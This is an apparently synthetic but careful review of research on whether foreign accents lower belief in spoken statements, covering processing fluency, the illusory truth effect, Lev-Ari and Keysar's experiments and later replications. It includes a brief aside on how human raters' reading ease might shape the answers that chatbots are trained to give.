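# Foreign accents, unfamiliar dialects and perceived credibility

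## Accents, ease of understanding and judgments of truth

Linguists and psychologists study whether a speaker's accent changes how far listeners believe them. In the best-known study, published in 2010, the psychologists Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported that listeners rated trivia statements as less true when they heard them in a foreign accent. Later studies have found the same effect, no effect or the opposite effect, and researchers still disagree about what causes it where it does appear. The question is difficult partly because everyday talk about accents confuses several different things.

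### Accent, dialect and understanding

An accent is the way a speaker pronounces a language. Everybody has one, although people mostly notice accents that differ from their own. A foreign accent carries over features of the speaker's first language, so a Mandarin speaker's English may keep some Mandarin vowels or rhythm. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, with its own vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation. Unlike an accent, a dialect can show in writing, as when a Scot writes "outwith" for "outside". The standard variety is the form that schools teach and officials write in, and people can speak it in any accent, including a foreign one.

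How strong an accent sounds is separate from how well listeners follow it. Intelligibility is how much of the speech a listener understands, which researchers can measure by having listeners write down what they heard. Comprehensibility is how easy the listener says the speech was to understand. Two people may both transcribe a sentence perfectly even though one of them finds it hard to understand. *The Evolution of Pronunciation Teaching and Research* (Levis, Derwing and Munro, 2022) defines accent strength, or accentedness, as the degree of difference from the accent the listener expects.

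In 1995, Munro and Derwing, two applied linguists in Canada, used recordings of second-language learners to distinguish accent strength, comprehensibility and intelligibility. Twenty-five years later, their paper *Foreign accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility, redux* described these measures as related but partially independent, and drew particular attention to speech that was heavily accented but still highly intelligible. Charles Nagle and Amanda Huensch have since repeated the work with learners of Spanish. Levis and colleagues report that comprehensibility and intelligibility were fairly closely related among those learners, and that accent strength was only loosely related to either.

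In a different experiment, reported in *Processing Time, Accent, and Comprehensibility*, Munro and Derwing (1995) timed twenty native English speakers as they judged whether statements were true or false. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Mandarin had recorded the statements. Listeners took longer to judge the Mandarin-accented statements, and they tended to take longer over statements they rated hard to understand. Their ratings of accent strength showed no relation to the time they took, though with so few listeners the experiment could easily have missed a weak one. Together, the two experiments suggest that listeners can understand an accented sentence fully and still need longer to process it, and that this extra effort does not simply rise with the strength of the accent. Experimenters testing whether difficulty lowers belief therefore cannot use accent strength as a stand-in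 for difficulty.

### Repetition, ease and truth

The idea that effort could affect belief comes from separate research on repetition. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later, the participants judged further batches that mixed some of the old statements with new ones. They rated the old statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true (Riesthuis and Woods, 2024, *That's just like, your opinion, man*). Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

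In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), British participants sorted trivia statements by topic, then rated a mixture of repeated and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Such judgments, usually about statements whose truth the participant doesn't know, are called truth ratings. Across the 567 people whose data were analysed, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap appeared immediately and after a day, a week and a month, though it shrank as the delay grew.

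The most complete meta-analysis of the illusory truth effect is Ye, Attali and colleagues' *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026), which pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the spread of the ratings, with an adjustment for small samples. The uncorrected average was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.64), according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*. Ye and colleagues found clear signs that small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often happens because small studies that found nothing go unpublished. They corrected for this with a regression that relates each effect to the precision of its study and estimates what a very precise study would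 have found. The corrected average was 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44).

The correction therefore removed about a third of the apparent effect and left a real but modest one of 0.37. (Its similarity to the 0.38 scale points in Henderson's experiment is a coincidence, because the units differ.) Standard deviations were missing for 136 of the effect sizes and correlations between the old and new ratings for 282, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate them from other studies. Other ways of filling them in gave averages from 0.35 to 0.44. The correction method also works less well when results vary a great deal between studies, as these did. The effect also appeared with spoken statements, which is relevant to accents. Spoken statements gave an average of 0.30 and written ones 0.38, but the difference was not reliable. A further limitation is that nearly all the studies came from Europe and North America.

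Most researchers explain why repeated statements seem truer in terms of processing ease, the felt ease of taking in a message. (The literature calls this "processing fluency", which has nothing to do with how fluently a speaker talks.) A sentence is easier to take in the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is misattribution, which means treating a feeling that has one cause, here repetition, as evidence about something else.

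Relying on ease to judge truth makes some sense. Unkelbach (2007) proposed in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people do this because they have learned that ease goes with truth. For example, there is only one right answer to which country the city of Osorno is in, and many wrong ones, so atlases, timetables and news stories repeatedly place it in Chile, and no single wrong country comes up nearly as often. A well-read person will therefore find "Osorno is in Chile" slightly easier to take in than "Osorno is in Peru", and will usually be right to trust that feeling. If people learned this link, they should also be able to learn its opposite, and Ye and colleagues cite Unkelbach's work as showing that the effect reverses once participants come to associate ease with falsehood. A reviewer of their meta-analysis argued in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that ease does accompany things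 that make a statement credible, such as fit with prior knowledge, and that people go wrong because they are insensitive to where the ease came from.

Repetition does more than make a sentence easier to take in. Under the rival referential theory, a statement seems true when its concepts are already linked coherently in memory, and repetition strengthens those links. Ye and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible, and their data cannot decide between them. The difference matters for accents because a foreign accent may make a sentence harder to take in but does not affect the links between Osorno and Chile in the listener's memory. If the illusory truth effect comes mostly from such links, a large effect is weak evidence that accents change belief.

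An experiment that changes only how easy a statement is to process would give better evidence, and Reber and Schwarz (1999) ran one in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in coloured letters, with blue and red easy to read and green, yellow and light blue harder. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy ones true more often. They had not seen the statements before, and the colour of the letters carried no information about geography.

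Two details of this result limit what it implies about accents. Only judgments of the easy-to-read statements moved away from chance, so the experiment shows more clearly that clear print increases belief than that poor print reduces it. The effect of colour contrast is also smaller than that of repetition. The same reviewer warned in the *Peer Review File* against concluding that ease of perception matters less than ease of meaning, because nobody had matched the colours and the repetitions for how easy they felt. For the same reason, the 0.37 for repetition does not predict how much an accent should matter.

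Psychologists nonetheless group speech with print. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, list both easy-to-understand speech and easy-to-read type as things that raise truth ratings without repetition. Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in a review of how felt ease affects judgments, also cite the 2010 accent experiment. An accent differs from pale yellow lettering, though, because listeners know they are hearing it. Henderson and colleagues explain that when the source of the ease is conspicuous, people may trace the feeling to its real cause, and the effect on truth ratings can vanish. A heavy accent might therefore make speech harder to understand but also make listeners less likely to mistake that difficulty for a sign of falsehood, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

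### The trivia task

Most accent studies use the truth ratings found in repetition experiments but don't repeat the statements. Researchers write short factual statements that few people can confirm or deny, often testing them first on a separate group, and record them in native and foreign-accented voices. Participants hear the recordings one at a time and rate each statement on a scale, typically from "definitely false" to "definitely true". *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes the same kind of scale for repetition experiments. If different participants hear the same statement in different voices, a gap between the average ratings of native and accented recordings has to come from the voices, not the facts.

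The voice can affect judgments in this task only because the participants don't know the answers. A shift of a fraction of a scale point on a question about camels or capital cities is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would weigh an accented witness's testimony alongside other evidence.

A truth rating also differs from a rating of speaker credibility, which is how honest or competent the speaker seems. A listener may think a witness entirely honest but mistaken, or dislike a salesman and still accept his figures. Researchers who ask "how true is this?" and researchers who ask "how trustworthy is this person?" may therefore get different answers about the same accent without contradicting each other.

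In some repetition experiments, researchers marked certain sources as unreliable, for instance by telling participants that everything a particular voice said was false. Ye and colleagues found 16 effect sizes for sources marked this way. They averaged −0.21, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.02, compared with 0.43 when participants had no cue about truth. The group of studies is small and the analysis exploratory, but people's beliefs about a source appear able to eliminate the benefit of repetition. These participants had an explicit reason for doubt, which a foreign accent does not give, or should not.

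### Two ways an accent could lower belief

An accent could lower belief by marking the speaker as a member of a group. Listeners can infer that the speaker comes from somewhere else, and they may think people from there are less educated, say, or less trustworthy. This doesn't require the speech to be difficult, since Levis and colleagues note that even speech that is easy to follow can draw prejudiced judgments. Group membership may also help the speaker, because a listener may show lenience, which means judging a non-native speaker's statement more generously because the speaker is non-native.

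An accent could also lower belief by making speech harder to understand, if the listener mistakes the effort of understanding for a sign that the statement is dubious. Even a listener with no prejudice could make this mistake. If this explanation is right, anything that makes the speech easier to understand, such as practice with the accent or a written transcript, should restore belief, and listeners should believe a native speaker less over a crackling phone line. If an accent lowered belief only by marking the speaker as a member of a group, a transcript would make no difference, and the listener's opinion of the group would matter a great deal.

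Difficulty in understanding an accent seems to affect opinions of the speaker as well as truth ratings, so its effects are hard to separate from those of group membership. Charlotte Vaughn and Aubrey Whitty, in a chapter of the volume edited by Levis and colleagues, had listeners evaluate Korean speakers of English with and without a written text of the speech. Listeners who had the text first and then lost it judged the speakers less favourably. The speakers' nationality was the same throughout, so the change in ease seems to have altered opinions of the speakers. Ease also depends on the listener as much as on the speaker, since an accent that someone in Ohio finds hard to understand may be the one a listener in Lagos grew up with.

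### Raters and chatbot answers

Companies that build chatbots pay people to do a task similar to the trivia task. A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one, or gives each a score. The company uses records of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which predicts which answer raters would choose. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The records usually show which answer won but not why, so they don't distinguish a rater who picked the correct answer from one who picked the answer that merely felt right. Raters read the answers, so foreign accents play no part, but vocabulary, grammar and reading ease still can. Companies recruit raters in many countries, and a phrase that reads smoothly to someone who grew up with American English may slow down a rater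 who uses another variety or reads English as a second language. If raters mistake smoothness for correctness, as the students did with Reber and Schwarz's blue and red letters, the choice of raters could affect which answers a chatbot learns to give. This is an extrapolation from a study of coloured text about cities, and it needs evidence from raters themselves.

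## The view that accented statements are doubted because they are harder to process

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) proposed in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* that even unprejudiced listeners will believe foreign-accented speakers less, because they mistake the effort of understanding the accent for a sign that the statement is false. If so, listeners should doubt accented statements more even when the speaker's knowledge and honesty are irrelevant.

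Munro and Derwing had already linked accents to effort by timing listeners, and Reber and Schwarz had used coloured letters to link ease of reading to belief. Lev-Ari and Keysar also cite an experiment on rhyme, in which people judged "Woes unite foes" a more accurate description of how troubles affect adversaries than "Woes unite enemies", which means the same thing. Nobody had yet shown that the effort of listening to an accent lowers belief independently of the listener's opinion of foreigners.

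### The 2010 experiments

Three native and six non-native speakers of English each recorded 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can." In the first experiment, 30 native speakers of American English each heard 15 of the statements in native voices, 15 in mild foreign accents and 15 in heavy ones. The researchers varied which speaker read each statement across listeners. They also mixed in 17 example and filler statements from two more native speakers to make the accents less conspicuous.

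The labels "mild" and "heavy" refer to how hard the speakers were to understand. Four native speakers listened to samples and rated the difficulty of each voice, and Lev-Ari and Keysar grouped the non-native speakers by those ratings rather than using accent strength as a stand-in for difficulty. The mildly accented speakers' first languages were Polish, Turkish and Austrian German, and the heavily accented speakers' were Korean, Turkish and Italian.

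Before the listening began, the experimenter explained that the speakers were only reading aloud statements she had given them. Each participant then recorded five trivia statements, supposedly for later participants, and learned only afterwards which were true. The experimenter said that the voices they were about to hear belonged to past participants who had done the same. Participants would presumably realise that these speakers had not known whether their statements were true. The listeners rated each statement by marking a 14 cm line from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the researchers measured the distance from the false end. They excluded two listeners who had guessed the study's purpose, which left 28.

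The second experiment used the same recordings with 27 native English speakers, but this time the researchers told them that the study was about how difficulty in understanding speech affects whether people believe it. Listeners heard all five of a speaker's statements in a row, then rated how hard that speaker was to understand. The average truth ratings, in centimetres, were as follows.

| Speakers | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (listeners warned) |
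|---|---|---|
| Native | 7.59 | 7.47 |
| Mild accent | 6.95 | 7.52 |
| Heavy accent | 6.84 | 6.90 |

In Experiment 1, listeners rated statements in mild accents 0.64 cm lower than those of native speakers, and statements in heavy accents 0.75 cm lower, or 4.6% and 5.4% of the line. Both gaps were statistically reliable, but the difference between mild and heavy accents was not. Listeners leaned slightly towards believing the native speakers and rated the accented statements close to the 7 cm midpoint. Reber and Schwarz's students had likewise judged hard-to-read statements true at about the chance rate. "Doubted" is therefore a rather strong word for the accented statements, which lacked the small advantage that the native ones had.

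Among the warned listeners, mild accents did not lower truth ratings, but heavy accents still lowered them by 0.57 cm, about 4% of the line. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that people who know about the effect of difficulty try to correct for it, but succeed only when the difficulty is modest.

### How well the experiments isolate difficulty

The messenger procedure, in which speakers read from a script, removes any good reason to consider who is speaking, but it is less clear that it removes prejudice. In a talk whose transcript the University of Liverpool published, Lev-Ari explained that because the speakers were only reading, "you should not let prejudice influence your judgment." That is true, but listeners shouldn't have let processing difficulty influence their judgment either, and on her account they did. A listener who feels vaguely uneasy at a foreign voice could let that feeling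 affect their judgment of the statement in the same way as a feeling of effort, without considering what the speaker knows.

Lev-Ari and Keysar report that listeners could not identify the speakers' first languages, so stereotypes about particular nations are an unlikely cause, although listeners could still be wary of foreigners in general. But the procedure rules out the simplest form of the prejudice explanation, in which listeners reason that the speaker, being foreign, probably doesn't know much about giraffes.

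The near-equal ratings for mild and heavy accents in Experiment 1 are a problem for the difficulty account. If effort lowers belief, more effort should lower it more. Listeners who merely sorted voices into native and foreign would produce roughly the ratings that appeared. Lev-Ari and Keysar had anticipated the problem and suggested that a heavy accent may be so noticeable that listeners realise why the speech is hard to process and partly correct for it. They may be right, but with that addition the account could fit a penalty for heavy accents that was larger than, equal to or smaller than the penalty for mild ones.

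The penalty for mild accents vanished in Experiment 2, after the researchers warned listeners that difficulty affects belief. This favours the difficulty account, because the warning gives listeners who mark down foreigners out of dislike no reason to stop. The result does not settle the matter, however, because the warning also told listeners roughly what the researchers expected to find. People who wish to look fair-minded might then raise their ratings of accented speakers, whatever had been lowering them. The researchers had excluded listeners from Experiment 1 for working out much the same thing.

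This time, listeners also heard five statements in a row from one speaker. People adapt to an unfamiliar accent within seconds, so the mild accents may have become easy to process with practice. That would also support the difficulty account, but it would mean that the warning had done nothing. No group heard the statements in blocks without the warning, so the effects of practice and the warning cannot be separated. Lev-Ari and Keysar say that their two experiments are not directly comparable.

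The listeners' difficulty ratings provide more direct support, since the harder they found a speaker to understand, the less true they rated that speaker's statements. But they rated difficulty after judging the statements, and someone who disliked a speaker might well call that speaker hard to follow. Lev-Ari and Keysar also tested the difficulty ratings and the accent categories in separate statistical models, which left open whether accent still mattered once difficulty was accounted for. The accent categories improved the model's fit more (a chi-squared of 11.3 against 5.9), but they also used one more parameter.

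Two of the paper's broader claims rest on little data. Lev-Ari and Keysar say that knowing the facts did not protect listeners from the effect, but listeners in Experiment 1 claimed such knowledge for only 6.1% of statements, or about 77 of 1,260 ratings spread over three kinds of voice. Every comparison between accents also depends on only three speakers per category. The statistical model allowed for differences between listeners and between statements but not between speakers, so one dull or hesitant speaker could have caused much of a 5% gap.

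### Practice with a Polish accent

If listeners doubt accented statements because they take more effort to understand, then making an accent easier to understand should restore some belief. Katarzyna Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari tested this in a 2021 study. They randomly assigned 220 native speakers of British English to hear one of two accents beforehand, which is a considerably better test than comparing mild accents with heavy ones.

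Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure and describe it in detail in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*. Listeners first heard eight short accounts, each in a different voice and averaging 179 words. One group heard them from Polish-accented speakers and the other from British speakers. Both groups then rated 50 trivia statements, half in each accent, on a scale from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Finally, to test intelligibility, they listened to eight sentences in a Polish accent and typed out what they heard. Barlow and colleagues also recalculated the average truth ratings from the original data.

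| Accounts heard beforehand | British-accented statements | Polish-accented statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| British speakers | 60.48 | 38.23 | 22.25 |
| Polish speakers | 57.96 | 43.77 | 14.19 |

About ten minutes of listening to Polish-accented speech thus reduced the gap by about 8 points, or a little over a third. Grabka and Lev-Ari's conference summary of the same experiment, *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, reports a reduction of 7.71 points with a standard error of 3.21. That gives a rough 95% interval of 1.4 to 14 points, so practice may have had a trivial effect or removed most of the gap. Belief in the Polish-accented speakers rose by 5.5 points. The other 2.5 points came from lower ratings for the British speakers. The difficulty account does not obviously predict that drop, though a change that small may be due to chance.

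Practice also seemed to improve understanding a great deal. Listeners who had heard Polish speakers correctly transcribed an average of 51.71 of the 60 content words (nouns, verbs and so on) in the transcription test, compared with 35.99 for the other listeners. Grabka and Lev-Ari then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. They estimated that better transcription accounted for 90.1% of the effect of practice on truth ratings, and took this as direct evidence that processing difficulty causes disbelief.

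That figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. The eight test sentences came from the accounts that listeners had heard at the start. The Polish group had already heard these exact recordings, while the British group had heard the sentences in British voices. The test therefore measured memory for particular recordings as well as skill with the accent. Barlow and colleagues also point out that the voices in every task came from the same 16 speakers, so listeners may have got used to these particular Poles and learned little about Polish accents in general.

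Mediation analysis has a further weakness here, because the researchers controlled who heard Polish speakers but not who became good at transcribing them. Listeners who transcribed the Polish speakers well may have met more Poles at work and thought better of them, so good transcription could go with belief without causing it. Practice could also have changed opinions directly. The accounts were crime reports and other police-style statements, and one speaker described coming home to find her house broken into and her jewellery gone. Ten minutes of listening to Polish victims might make anyone more sympathetic as well as better at following the accent. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it balances only the prejudice people had before the experiment.

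The transcription test also measured how many words listeners could identify, which is slightly different from the effort of understanding a sentence, the subject of the misattribution theory. The listeners without practice missed 40% of the content words. If they did as badly with the trivia, they may often not have known what they were being asked to believe, and one would expect a rating near 50 rather than the 38 they gave.

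### Why the 2021 gap was so much larger

The gap after British exposure covers 22% of the scale, more than four times the gap of about 5% found in 2010. The effect of repetition in Henderson and colleagues' experiment was also much smaller, at about 6% of the scale. Comparisons across scales are rough, but a small difference in ease of processing might produce a penalty of 5%, and a penalty of 22% suggests that something else also contributed.

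The instructions are the most likely place to look for an explanation. In Barlow and colleagues' description, the 2021 procedure had no stage in which participants acted as messengers. According to Lev-Ari's talk, the cover story was that police personnel learn to evaluate statements by victims and witnesses, and that the researchers wanted to compare them with the untrained public. It added that Poles were the largest foreign-born group in Britain and that some recordings might feature Polish speakers. Listeners therefore heard the trivia after an introduction about judging witnesses that named one nationality. Lev-Ari said in the talk that she and Boduch-Grabka had not tried to control for prejudice, and they accept in their paper that prejudice and processing difficulty may both have lowered belief.

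The 2021 ratings look more like suspicion than uncertainty. Accented statements were rated near the middle of the scale in 2010 but well below the middle in 2021, when Lev-Ari described a peak at around 10 to 15 out of 100 for Polish speakers and 70 to 80 for British speakers. The 2021 listeners could also notice the contrast more easily, because they heard one foreign accent in exactly half of the statements, while the 2010 listeners heard five foreign accents among many native voices.

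The listeners differed too. Barlow and colleagues note that many of the 2021 participants worked in the public sector, including the police, and that the researchers had screened out anyone with Polish friends or family. (Lev-Ari said that the pandemic had ended a plan to recruit police personnel specifically.) People with little experience of an accent should find it harder to process, which would fit the difficulty account, but they may also hold stronger views about its speakers. Barlow and colleagues also suggest that the original instructions may have exaggerated every difference by encouraging people to use the whole scale. Their own replication found no gap between the accents.

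The share of the gap that practice removed is better evidence than the gap itself of how much processing difficulty contributes. It could underestimate that contribution, because ten minutes is not long to learn an accent, or overestimate it, if the exposure improved opinions of Poles. Listeners who had heard Polish speakers still showed a 14-point gap, and Lev-Ari gave the short exposure and remaining prejudice as two possible reasons. In Royal Holloway's *Study shows we can reduce people's bias against non-native speakers* (2021), she suggested that diversity can reduce discrimination against non-native speakers. The result gives that some support, though almost two-thirds of the gap remained.

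### Noise and the opinion of the speaker

Background noise makes speech harder to process without making the speaker sound foreign, so it allows a cleaner test of this view. Bernard, Proust and Clément (2014) used noise in this way in *The medium helps the message*, a study of French children aged three to five. In each story, a girl hid an object in one of two coloured boxes, and two toy characters disagreed about which box it was in. One character's statement had a faint low roar in the background, and the other's had a louder one. The child then said where the object was.

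The four-year-olds chose the box named in the clearer sentence 58.9% of the time and the five-year-olds 65.5%, both above the chance level of 50%. In a second experiment, with a lost dog, the figures were 62.9% for four-year-olds and 62.1% for five-year-olds. Three-year-olds chose at chance in both experiments, and a separate group of three-year-olds, asked how clearly they heard each recording, did not reliably distinguish clear recordings from noisy ones. All the children who made the choices could repeat all the sentences, so the older ones were not just rejecting sentences they couldn't make out. In a third experiment, the noise slowed four-year-olds' responses by about 180 milliseconds and five-year-olds' by about 90, without making them less accurate.

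Bernard and colleagues measured acceptance of a statement, which is close to what a truth rating measures. They also asked which of the two characters the children preferred, and the children showed no preference for the clearer one, as one would expect if effort makes a statement less believable directly, without first lowering the child's opinion of the speaker. However, the children had only the sound to judge by and had to pick one of two contradictory sentences, so a very weak inclination would be enough to change their choices. That task is very different from an adult rating a single statement on a 14 cm line. When the paper came out, Bernard and colleagues knew of no test of whether background noise affects credibility among adults.

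Research on adults has mostly measured what they think of the speaker. In *I don't like you because you're hard to understand* (2015, published as a journal article in 2016), Dragojevic and Giles played people a story in a standard American or Punjabi accent, with or without white noise. Listeners judged the speakers more harshly when there was noise, and their reported ease of processing accounted for the effect. This is a fairly clear case of misattribution, because the listeners blamed the speakers for difficulty caused by noise in the recording.

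*The fluency principle* (Dragojevic, Giles and colleagues, 2017) compared heavy with mild versions of the same accent, Punjabi in one experiment and Mandarin in another. Listeners rated the heavily accented speakers lower on status (traits such as intelligence and competence) but not on solidarity (traits such as warmth and friendliness). The researchers tested whether this was because a heavy accent made speakers seem more typical of their group, and so attracted more of the stereotypes about it, or because it made their speech harder to process. Listeners did find the heavily accented speakers more typical, but this did not account for the lower status ratings. Difficulty processing the speech did, partly by putting listeners in a worse mood.

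This is good evidence that difficulty itself matters, since the speaker's group stayed the same while the effort changed. But Dragojevic and his colleagues asked about the person, so it is not evidence about belief in statements. The same limit applies to Roessel and Schoel (2019), *Shedding new light*, which found that people judged job candidates with strong accents less hirable than those with native-like pronunciation, and even ignored how good the candidates' arguments were.

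The two kinds of judgment may still be connected. Dragojevic and colleagues suggest that many people hold the speaker responsible for making speech easy to follow, and so take their own effort as a sign that the speaker is unable or unwilling to communicate clearly. Listeners who decide that a speaker is incompetent then have another reason, though a poor one, to doubt what the speaker says. Difficulty could therefore lower belief both by making the statement feel wrong and by making the speaker seem unreliable. Lev-Ari and Keysar's messenger procedure should prevent the second effect, because it made the speaker's competence irrelevant. In ordinary conversation, people usually vouch for what they say, so both effects could occur at once. The drop in belief might then be larger than the 5% found in 2010, even if difficulty were the only cause.

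## The view that listeners respond to who is speaking

According to the identity view, what an accent reveals about a speaker affects how much listeners believe that person, even when they can easily understand every word. The difficulty account predicts only that a foreign accent lowers belief, but under the identity view it could also raise it.

This flexibility makes the view hard to test. If prejudice can lower belief, generosity can raise it, and the two can cancel out, almost any result fits the view after the fact. The most useful experiments change who seems to be speaking while keeping the words or the recording the same, or separately measure what listeners think of the speaker's group.

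### Witnesses and investment partners

Some of the evidence that accents lower trust comes from mock trials. In 2007 the psychologist Lara Frumkin showed 174 undergraduates a video of a woman testifying about a burglary. Three women of German, Mexican and Lebanese background each recorded the same script twice, once in a General American accent and once in a foreign one. This method, called the matched-guise technique, keeps differences in appearance or manner of speaking from being mistaken for effects of accent. The students rated the General American versions as more accurate, credible and prestigious, and less deceptive.

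In *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases*, Frumkin, Stone and Spiller (2025) showed the same videos to 703 Londoners. Of these, 362 watched a human witness and 341 watched a computer-animated avatar that resembled her and spoke with her recorded voice. Participants rated the witness on seven qualities, including accuracy and credibility, which the researchers added into one score. Neither accent nor country of origin changed the score overall, but the Lebanese woman scored lower in her foreign accent than in General American, and lower than the German and Mexican women did in their foreign accents.

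She also scored lower than her own avatar, which used the same recording. The difficulty account doesn't easily explain this, because the accent was equally hard to follow in both videos and only the apparent speaker differed. However, this was one of twelve combinations, and the researchers had made no firm prediction about avatars. The people who watched humans were also about eight years older on average than those who watched avatars. Listeners may have been responding to the woman they saw, but the result needs to be replicated.

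In *Not all eyewitnesses are equal* (Frumkin and Stone, 2020), 254 participants rated eyewitnesses with higher-status accents more favourably than those with lower-status accents. Researchers sometimes cite this as a study of foreign accents, but Frumkin and colleagues describe it as a comparison of General British with non-standard speakers. The witness's race and age mattered too, which suggests that accent was one part of participants' impression of the whole person.

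All three studies mainly measured how credible listeners found the speaker. That is closer to belief in the statement for an eyewitness than for someone reading out facts about giraffes, because the main reason to accept testimony about a burglary is that the witness saw it and is telling the truth.

Ratings of this kind also depend on what participants are willing to admit. Torre, White, Goslin and colleagues (2024), in *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*, avoided this problem by measuring trust by how much money people invested. They had 84 native speakers of British English play an investment game against recorded voices. In each of 20 rounds, the player heard the partner say a sentence, received a notional £8 and decided how much to invest. The partner received three times the investment and could return some of it. Generous partners returned between 120% and 240%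 of the player's investment, and mean partners between nothing and 120%. Every player met four partners, each with a different British accent.

Players invested an average of £4.55 per round with partners who had the standard southern accent, £4.26 with London partners, £4.17 with Plymouth partners and £4.14 with Birmingham partners. The standard accent thus attracted 29 to 41 pence more, or about 4% to 5% of the stake. The partner's conduct mattered roughly ten times as much, since players invested £6.14 with generous partners and £2.40 with mean ones. Although players quickly learned whether a partner was generous, the small effect of accent did not reliably shrink over the 20 rounds.

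All four accents were native, so difficulty in understanding them is an unlikely explanation, although Torre and colleagues didn't measure it. They also had only three speakers for each accent, and found signs that players trusted slower speakers more. Participants heard foreign accents only in a questionnaire after the game, where they rated the trustworthiness of voices from 1 to 7. Native speakers averaged 4.38 and foreign-accented speakers 4.18. This small gap again concerns trust in the person, and it rests on one speaker for each of five foreign accents, some of whom scored higher than some of the native speakers.

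A strong accent does not always count against the speaker. In *Where are you from?*, Birney, Rabinovich and Morton (2020) found that its effect on how people in Britain perceived non-native speakers depended on the status of the speaker's country. A woman from a low-status country made a better personal impression with a strong accent than with a weak one. For a woman from a high-status country, a strong accent led to more negative perceptions of her as a member of a group. If these impressions depended only on the effort of understanding an accent, a strong accent should have done the same harm whichever country she came from.

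### Written statements from a foreigner

The clearest evidence that a foreign identity can make a speaker more believable comes from experiments without speech. When participants read a statement on a screen, the words are equally easy to understand no matter who supposedly said them, so any difference in ratings must come from what participants think of the speaker.

Fairchild and Papafragou ran an experiment of this kind in 2018. Participants read short biographies of two English speakers, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. They then rated how much sense written sentences made, believing that one of the two speakers had said them. The important sentences were true but oddly weak, such as "Some giraffes have long necks." People usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", an inference that linguists call a scalar implicature, so the sentence seems to imply that other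 giraffes have short necks. Participants accepted such sentences more readily from the foreign speaker. Fairchild and Papafragou concluded that people forgive a foreigner's poor choice of words because they attribute it to limited command of the language. Researchers often call this pragmatic lenience, because it concerns how people use words rather than whether they have their facts right.

*Pragmatic and knowledge range lenience towards foreigners* (Lorenzoni, Pagliarini and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in Italian and then extended it to trivia. Its 244 participants read about Claudia, a student from Rome, and Svetlana, a student from Moldova, each with an accent so strong that classmates made fun of it. Participants rated how much sense sentences made on a scale from 1 to 5. Weak statements such as "Some frogs are amphibians" averaged 2.55 when attributed to Svetlana and 2.49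 when attributed to Claudia. The difference was statistically reliable but only about a fifteenth of the spread of the ratings.

In the second study, with 239 new participants, Lorenzoni and colleagues replaced the weak statements with little-known facts, such as "The capital of Botswana is Gaborone." Participants again rated how much sense the statements made. In the third study, 115 participants instead rated how true the statements were, on a slider from 1 to 100. A Lithuanian student replaced Svetlana, because Moldovan is closely related to Italian. A photograph and national flag accompanied each statement to remind participants who had said it. Both studies also included statements that everybody could judge, such as one about needing a racket to play tennis.

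| Statements | Italian speaker | Foreign speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unknown facts (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.99 |
| Study 2, obviously true | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Study 2, obviously false | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Study 3, unknown facts (1 to 100) | 48.68 | 50.19 |
| Study 3, obviously true | 94.94 | 94.08 |
| Study 3, obviously false | 4.94 | 5.39 |

Participants in both studies rated unknown facts slightly higher when they came from the foreigner. The gap in the third study was 1.52 points, with a standard error of 0.49 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.5 points. That is much smaller than the 5% penalty that Lev-Ari and Keysar found in 2010, and in the opposite direction. The difficulty account predicts no gap when everyone reads the same text, and negative stereotypes would lower the foreigner's ratings.

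Whether the gap shows extra trust is less certain. In all six rows of the table, the foreigner's average is closer to the middle of the scale than the Italian's. Participants rated her obvious truths as slightly less true and her obvious falsehoods as slightly less false. The differences for the obvious statements are tiny, and Lorenzoni and colleagues did not test each of them separately, so this pattern may be chance. But it would also appear if people were a little less sure how to judge a foreigner's statements and so gave ratings nearer the middle. Because the Italian's unknown facts happened to average just below the middle, ratings nearer the middle would look like extra trust in the foreigner.

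The same pull toward the midpoint might help explain the 2010 results. Lev-Ari and Keysar's listeners rated native speakers' statements above the midpoint of the scale and accented speakers' statements close to it, so the pull would look like distrust. It can't explain the 2021 British experiment, in which ratings of Polish-accented speakers fell well below the midpoint. A fairly simple test would use unknown statements that sound plausible, so that the native speaker's average lies well above the midpoint. Lenience should then raise the foreign speaker's ratings above that average, whereas uncertainty should lower them toward the midpoint.

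Participants in the third study also liked the Lithuanian student better. On a 100-point scale of general feeling, they rated her 77.05 and the Italian 73.87, and they found her more reliable and more pleasant. If liking had made her statements seem truer, the participants who preferred her most should have believed her most, but Lorenzoni and colleagues found no such correlation. With 115 people and such small differences, a weak correlation would have been easy to miss.

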